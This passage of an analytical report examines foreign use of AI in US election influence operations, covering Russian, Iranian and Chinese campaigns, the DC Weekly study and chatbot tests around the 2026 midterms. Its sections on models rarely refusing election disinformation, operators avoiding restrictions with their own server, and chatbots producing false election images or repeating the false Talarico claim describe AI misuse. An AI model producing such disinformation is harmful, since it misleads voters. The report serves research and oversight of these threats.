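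The operators did not meet ODNI's second condition, developing a sophisticated model of their own, in any ordinary sense. Their server did let them meet much of the first, overcoming AI tools' restrictions without being detected, because they no longer depended on a provider. They failed only at staying undetected, since researchers had already traced several of the sites to Dougan. This casts more doubt on ODNI's list of conditions than on its judgment that AI was an accelerant, because a mediocre model built by someone else was enough to keep 100 fake news sites supplied with articles.

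### Iran

The Iranian case is better documented because the operators used ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (9 August 2024) described four websites that posed as news outlets and belonged to a network Microsoft calls Storm-2035. One, Nio Thinker, insulted Trump for a liberal audience. Another, Savannah Time, claimed to be a trusted conservative source in Savannah. Microsoft concluded from the sites' source code and from signs in the articles that the operators were likely using AI tools to rephrase stolen American articles, write headlines and choose keywords to attract search traffic.

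A week later OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts belonging to the same operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators had used them to generate long articles for five websites, some posing as progressive and some as conservative, and short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. For some of the comments, they had asked ChatGPT to reword what other users had posted. The main subjects were Gaza, Israel's presence at the Olympics and the US election. The operation also posted about fashion and beauty, possibly to make its social media accounts look real.

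OpenAI added in a fuller account, *Operation “STORM-2035”* (October 2024), that the articles were typically 700 to 900 words long and that the operators had also asked for tips on social media engagement. One user requested an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's, but OpenAI never found that article online.

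Most of the posts that OpenAI identified had few or no likes, shares or comments, and the company found no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. It placed the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure published by the Brookings Institution. That rating means the operators were active on several platforms, but there was no evidence that real people had picked up their content or shared it widely.

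These reports match ODNI's description of Iran's operations on almost every point, including the two languages and the fake news sites aimed at both parties. However, an outsider can't assume that the agencies reached the finding independently. OpenAI said in August that it had shared its information with the government, and ODNI first mentioned Iran's use of AI in an update three weeks later, though the agencies may have had better sources of their own.

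The websites published little, a detail that ODNI left out. In August, Microsoft put one site's output at around ten articles a week. In October, after OpenAI's ban, it put each outlet's output at about eight. One person could write that much without AI, though AI probably saved the operators labor and gave them passable English and Spanish. The ban did not end the operation. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a further round of bans, of operators who wrote their requests in Persian and got back batches of comments in English and Spanish. This is a direct example of the language help an official had described to reporters in September 2024.

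The Treasury's sanctions of 31 December also covered Iran's Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Treasury alleged that the center had planned operations since at least 2023 to incite tensions among American voters. Neither the Treasury nor the State Department, whose statement The Iran Primer reproduces in *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*, alleged that the center had used AI or was connected with Storm-2035. Iran's best-known effort of the campaign was a hacking operation that stole material from Trump's team and sent it to journalists and people associated with Biden's campaign.

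### China

In an April 2024 headline on its policy blog, Microsoft wrote that China "ramps AI content". Two weeks later, the company wrote that China differed from Russia in its growing use of AI in "election-related influence campaigns". Microsoft judged that Chinese actors were using AI effectively to create and enhance images, memes and videos.

That is hard to reconcile with two of ODNI's September findings, that Russia ranked first for the amount of AI content and that China was not using AI for operations aimed at US election outcomes. The ranking may have changed, since the Russian server came into use between the two assessments. Microsoft also compared methods, while ODNI compared amounts. The difference over China may depend on what counts as targeting an outcome.

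The audience figures are of little help in judging the effect of AI. In August Microsoft said that an unnamed Chinese actor had used generative AI with "limited to no impact". Its highest audience figures for China are for a group it calls Storm-1852, whose short videos criticized the government or mocked Biden. One drew more than 145,000 views and some drew hundreds of thousands. Most of the group's fake personas posed as conservative Trump voters, and a few posted against Trump. According to Microsoft's September report, the group posted original videos edited from news footage within four to five hours of the July attempt on Trump's life. Microsoft did not say that AI had made the videos or the personas, so the group may have achieved this speed and reach without it.

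ODNI listed AI-generated news anchors among China's methods. Microsoft did not mention them in any of the three election reports it issued between August and October, so it gave no figure for how many Americans watched them during the campaign.

Microsoft documented attacks on particular politicians by Taizi Flood, also known as Spamouflage, a group it links to China's Ministry of Public Security. From July the group criticized several Republicans who had denounced Beijing, including Representatives Barry Moore and Michael McCaul and Senators Marco Rubio and Marsha Blackburn. Some real users responded to the posts about Moore. The campaign against Blackburn, which also promoted her Democratic opponent, had received "virtually no authentic engagement" by late October, Microsoft found. These cases confirm ODNI's October finding that China was working against candidates for Congress. Microsoft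 reported no use of AI in them, which is consistent with ODNI's distinction. However, it did not report testing the posts for AI.

### How much the companies could see

OpenAI had the most direct evidence of how operators used AI, because it could read their requests and match the answers with published posts. That let it connect the Iranian websites with the social media accounts for the first time. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022. No single company could have established all of this, since each sees mainly its own service. When OpenAI ran the operation's beauty pictures through a detection tool, for example, it learned only that its own image generator had not made them, not whether another company's had.

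The published cases probably overrepresent operators who relied on commercial services. OpenAI can read and publish the requests that operators make to ChatGPT, but operators who run a downloaded model leave no record with any AI provider. To learn of that use, outsiders have to wait for a leak or for an editor who forgets to delete the chatbot's remarks. The cases therefore can't be added up into a total for any country. The reports also mostly leave out private channels, and none covers the voice messages in regional accents that an intelligence official had mentioned in July.

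Low engagement figures may partly reflect early detection, because an account stops gaining an audience once a company removes it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieved little, although anyone could check the public likes and shares while the posts were still up. To estimate how many votes a fake changed, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. Neither the companies nor the Treasury tried to do that.

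## How the judgment compares with experiments and the 2026 midterms

Company reports and sanctions documents establish that foreign actors used AI in 2024, but not how much it helped them, because nobody could observe the same operations without it. DC Weekly, a Russian site that posed as an American news outlet, allows something close to that comparison because it switched to AI partway through its operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after the switch. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, also traced some of the Walz fabrications.

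### DC Weekly before and after AI

The operators used the site to pass off invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, as news. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The site's ordinary news probably served mainly to make it look like a working newspaper.

Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied that news from other outlets, largely RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and replaced the outlets' names with DC Weekly's. From that day, the articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere, now mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first reworded articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers had downloaded almost everything on the site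 before the BBC exposed it that December, and they analyzed the 22,889 articles from April to November.

After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before the slump as their baseline. Including the slump would have exaggerated AI's effect on output.

They also measured the range of topics. A statistical model grouped words that tend to occur together into 28 topics and estimated the share *p* of each article that belonged to each topic. The entropy of an article, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, is zero for an article about one topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it increased with every number of topics the researchers tried.

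Wack and colleagues concluded that AI had let the site cover a wider range of subjects. The entropy figure is weaker support for this than it looks, because it averages a score for each article. A site could cover 20 subjects and still score zero if each article kept to one. The change in the site's sources is better evidence. Before using AI, the operators depended on outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could add that slant to a Fox News report or translate a Russian one.

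For the persuasion test, the researchers drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Readers rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles raised it slightly more than the AI versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site seemed equally credible to readers in both periods.

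The term "accelerant" closely fits this result. The operators did the same work faster and produced more articles, each about as persuasive as before. Their influence probably grew less than their output, because similar articles on the CopyCop sites seem to have found few readers.

Results from one site may not apply to foreign influence operations in general. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things in September 2023, such as staff or budget. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave every news site more to publish. The survey found no significant difference between two sets of ten articles, but that doesn't prove the sets were equal. The study also covers only text, from a model that was already old by the 2024 election.

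Surprisingly, the leaked notes showed that the operators had AI score possible source articles for importance and explain each score. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the tax agency, for example, received 75. The researchers presume that the operators used the scores to help decide what the site would republish, which would mean AI helped select stories as well as write them.

### Experiments on persuasion

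The DC Weekly survey borrowed its main measure from an earlier experiment, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, which dates from December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, had GPT-3 write new ones on the same topics, and questioned 8,221 Americans:

| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main claim |
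|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, after discarding two of 18 that missed the point | 45.6% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, written from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

With a little human help, GPT-3 matched the propagandists and then outperformed them. The best results came from people working with the tool, which also supports describing generative AI as an "accelerant".

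These percentages don't translate into votes. The claims concerned matters on which few Americans have firm opinions, such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall, and respondents answered during the same survey. Opinions about a presidential candidate are much harder to change. But Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well as GPT-3, and the 2025 study also tested output from GPT-3's generation of models. Neither experiment rules out that the models of 2026 write more persuasive propaganda than people do, and neither tested conversations with a chatbot, which can answer a reader's objections.

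### Whether models refuse

ODNI based its first condition on the assumption that restrictions on AI tools hindered foreign actors. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested that assumption for text. They gave 13 models 2,200 requests for material that a British disinformation campaign could use, either false voting information or claims about members of Parliament. They did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Only three models explicitly refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. Overall, the models refused 12.4 percent of the requests about politicians and 6.8 percent of those about voting.

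Some of this compliance is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the requests looked harmless, such as one for the profile of a left-wing resident of a named town. A model that refused them all would be useless for ordinary political writing. The models that refused most also turned down some innocent questions about elections, and they more often refused to write in a right-wing voice than in a left-wing one.

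The newest of the 13 models came out in April 2024, so the results describe tools that were available when ODNI published its judgment. For written material, foreign actors often had no restriction to overcome. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in September 2024 that foreign actors were behind on all three conditions, unless the official was thinking mainly of video and audio or of the difficulty of staying undetected.

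The same study casts doubt on the official's remark that AI content was less believable than people might expect. In experiments, 2,340 British participants mistook text from nine of the 13 models for human writing more than half the time on average. Meta's Llama 3 did best, at 62 percent. Most models did worst when imitating local residents in posts about a false change to the date of a local election.

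Image safeguards also had gaps two years later. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reported that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in text prompts but still produced images that supported false election claims. Most also could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

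### The Talarico video

The best-documented foreign fake of the 2026 midterms appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group behind the hit-and-run video of 2024. These details come from *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which Jessica Brandt, the Center's former director, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations the day before the election.

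Storm-1516 had made much the same accusation against Tim Walz two years earlier, in a video that got nearly 5 million views in less than a day, almost six times as many as this one. A Senate race attracts less attention than a presidential one, so the drop doesn't show that the group had become less skilled, but better AI tools had not brought it a bigger audience either. Talarico had already been the subject of a deepfake in March, when the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans released an ad in which an AI-generated version of him recited his old tweets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

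Nearly 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether Talarico had faced accusations of sexual abuse. Two of them, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. So did the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results, citing sources that didn't mention the matter. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms. ODNI's 2024 updates described no similar case of chatbots repeating a false claim.

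Brandt attributes this to a "data void", a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. When a falsehood is a few hours old, nobody has had time to rebut it, so a chatbot that searches the web finds little else. She concluded that AI is now a way of distributing influence content as well as making it, and that a claim carries more authority in a chatbot's answer than in a post.

Brandt also wrote that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a meme could. NewsGuard's test doesn't show this, because it checked the chatbots' answers and didn't measure how many voters asked. Somebody who asks whether a candidate has been accused of abuse has probably heard the rumor already, so the chatbot is more likely to do harm by confirming the rumor than by spreading it. Brandt thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted chatbots deliberately or had reached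 them by luck.

A test published the same month suggests that the problem was not limited to two companies. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, questioned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French model, on contested topics. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI reported that about 70 percent of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. GDI deliberately chose data voids, subjects that mainstream news hardly covers, so the rate for ordinary questions about American politics would presumably be far lower.

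### Company and official reports in 2026

Most of the other operations that companies exposed in 2026 had little to do with the midterms. On 8 October OpenAI described two of them in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian one worked in Latin America, where it tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and meddled in the politics of countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators set up a fake research center and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of the center's published research.

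The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, one of the methods ODNI had warned about in September 2024. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. It used ChatGPT to write the personas and the articles. Linvill thought the articles were authentic enough that real editors published them. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but Antoniuk reported that these appear to have drawn little attention. OpenAI compared the campaigns and found that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. In internal reports, the operatives claimed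 further successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament, but they had an incentive to exaggerate to their bosses.

Two earlier cases followed the same pattern. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). ChatGPT had written social media posts advertising the institute's website. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that ChatGPT had not written the website itself, which contained plagiarized academic work and apparently machine-translated texts.

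Operators from China tried to turn Americans against new data centers by playing on worries about energy prices. OpenAI said in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own accounts. A related campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, and OpenAI found that most of the campaign's posts got little or no response. OpenAI was itself a target, so it had reasons both to publicize the attempt and to stress that it had failed.

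Neither campaign was about candidates. Cook (2026) wrote in *How China Might Target US Midterms*, just before the vote, that Chinese influence campaigns were not visible, though she thought Beijing could still use the messaging app WeChat or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Her assessment is close to ODNI's September 2024 finding on China.

In September 2026, officials told Congress that the spread of AI tools had led a wider variety of actors to take up influence campaigns, Matishak reported. The company reports only hint at this. The officials named Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, along with foreign groups that have fewer resources. Brandt had described the same trend in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *AI, Espionage, and Influence, With Jessica Brandt*. She also pointed to commercial firms that run influence campaigns for hire, which make it harder to tell which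 government is behind a campaign. If the officials are right, AI has brought in new actors as well as speeding up the work of Russia, Iran and China. But they published no list of the new actors and no evidence that any of them had reached American voters.

The public had no official account to compare with these reports. According to Matishak, the administration planned two more classified assessments before the election but no declassified information or warnings. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported that the administration had already left foreign election threats out of the annual worldwide threat assessment, for the first time in nearly a decade. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore means comparing a judgment based on secret intelligence with cases that companies and researchers happened to catch, and outsiders could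 not easily tell a quiet midterm campaign from a poorly observed one.

### An accelerant or a change in kind

Most cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI is still an accelerant. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the malicious users it caught were adding AI to their existing ways of working, not building new ones around it. The Russian operators in Latin America still hired people, and Storm-1516 reused its old plot. Operations that reached a larger audience usually did so through a real news outlet or a popular social media platform.

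The argument for a change in kind rests on two roles that ODNI did not discuss in 2024. The first is the chatbot as a channel. Every route that ODNI listed, from prominent figures to fake websites, put the material in front of voters, who could judge it themselves. A chatbot processes the material and gives them a conclusion, sometimes without a source they could check. Brandt concedes that search engines also used to return Kremlin propaganda on neglected topics. Search engines, however, at least displayed the name of the site. The false answers about Talarico came from products that Google and Microsoft offer to the general public.

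There is less evidence for AI's other role, as a planner. The scores at DC Weekly are an early example, but they date from 2023, a year before the accelerant judgment, so they can't show that anything has changed since that judgment. Brandt worries more about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents researchers at Vanderbilt University made public. GoLaxy had compiled profiles of members of Congress (more than a hundred, as Brandt recalled) and used AI to produce more personalized messages. An operator with such data could test many variations and keep whatever worked. According to the documents, GoLaxy has worked for the Chinese government, but Brandt cited no GoLaxy campaign against American voters. Personalization may also be overrated. In an experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were not significantly more persuasive than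 untailored ones.

The Talarico case also shows a gap in ODNI's three conditions, which all concern the abilities of foreign actors. If Storm-1516 wasn't aiming at chatbots, it got the extra distribution without needing any of those abilities.

| Condition | September 2024 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past AI tools' restrictions undetected | Officials said foreign actors were behind, but most models that Williams and colleagues tested rarely refused to write election disinformation. | Chatbots still made false election images, Ahmed reported. OpenAI detected several operations; nobody knows how many it missed. |
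| Building sophisticated models | Officials said foreign actors were behind. A Russian network ran its own server, probably with a downloaded model. | A likely Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models, OpenAI found. Combining existing tools makes building one less necessary. |
| Targeting and distributing content well | Officials said foreign actors were behind, though Russia knew which states to target. | Iranian operators got fake journalists into real outlets. Chatbots repeated the Talarico claim, perhaps without any plan by its makers. |
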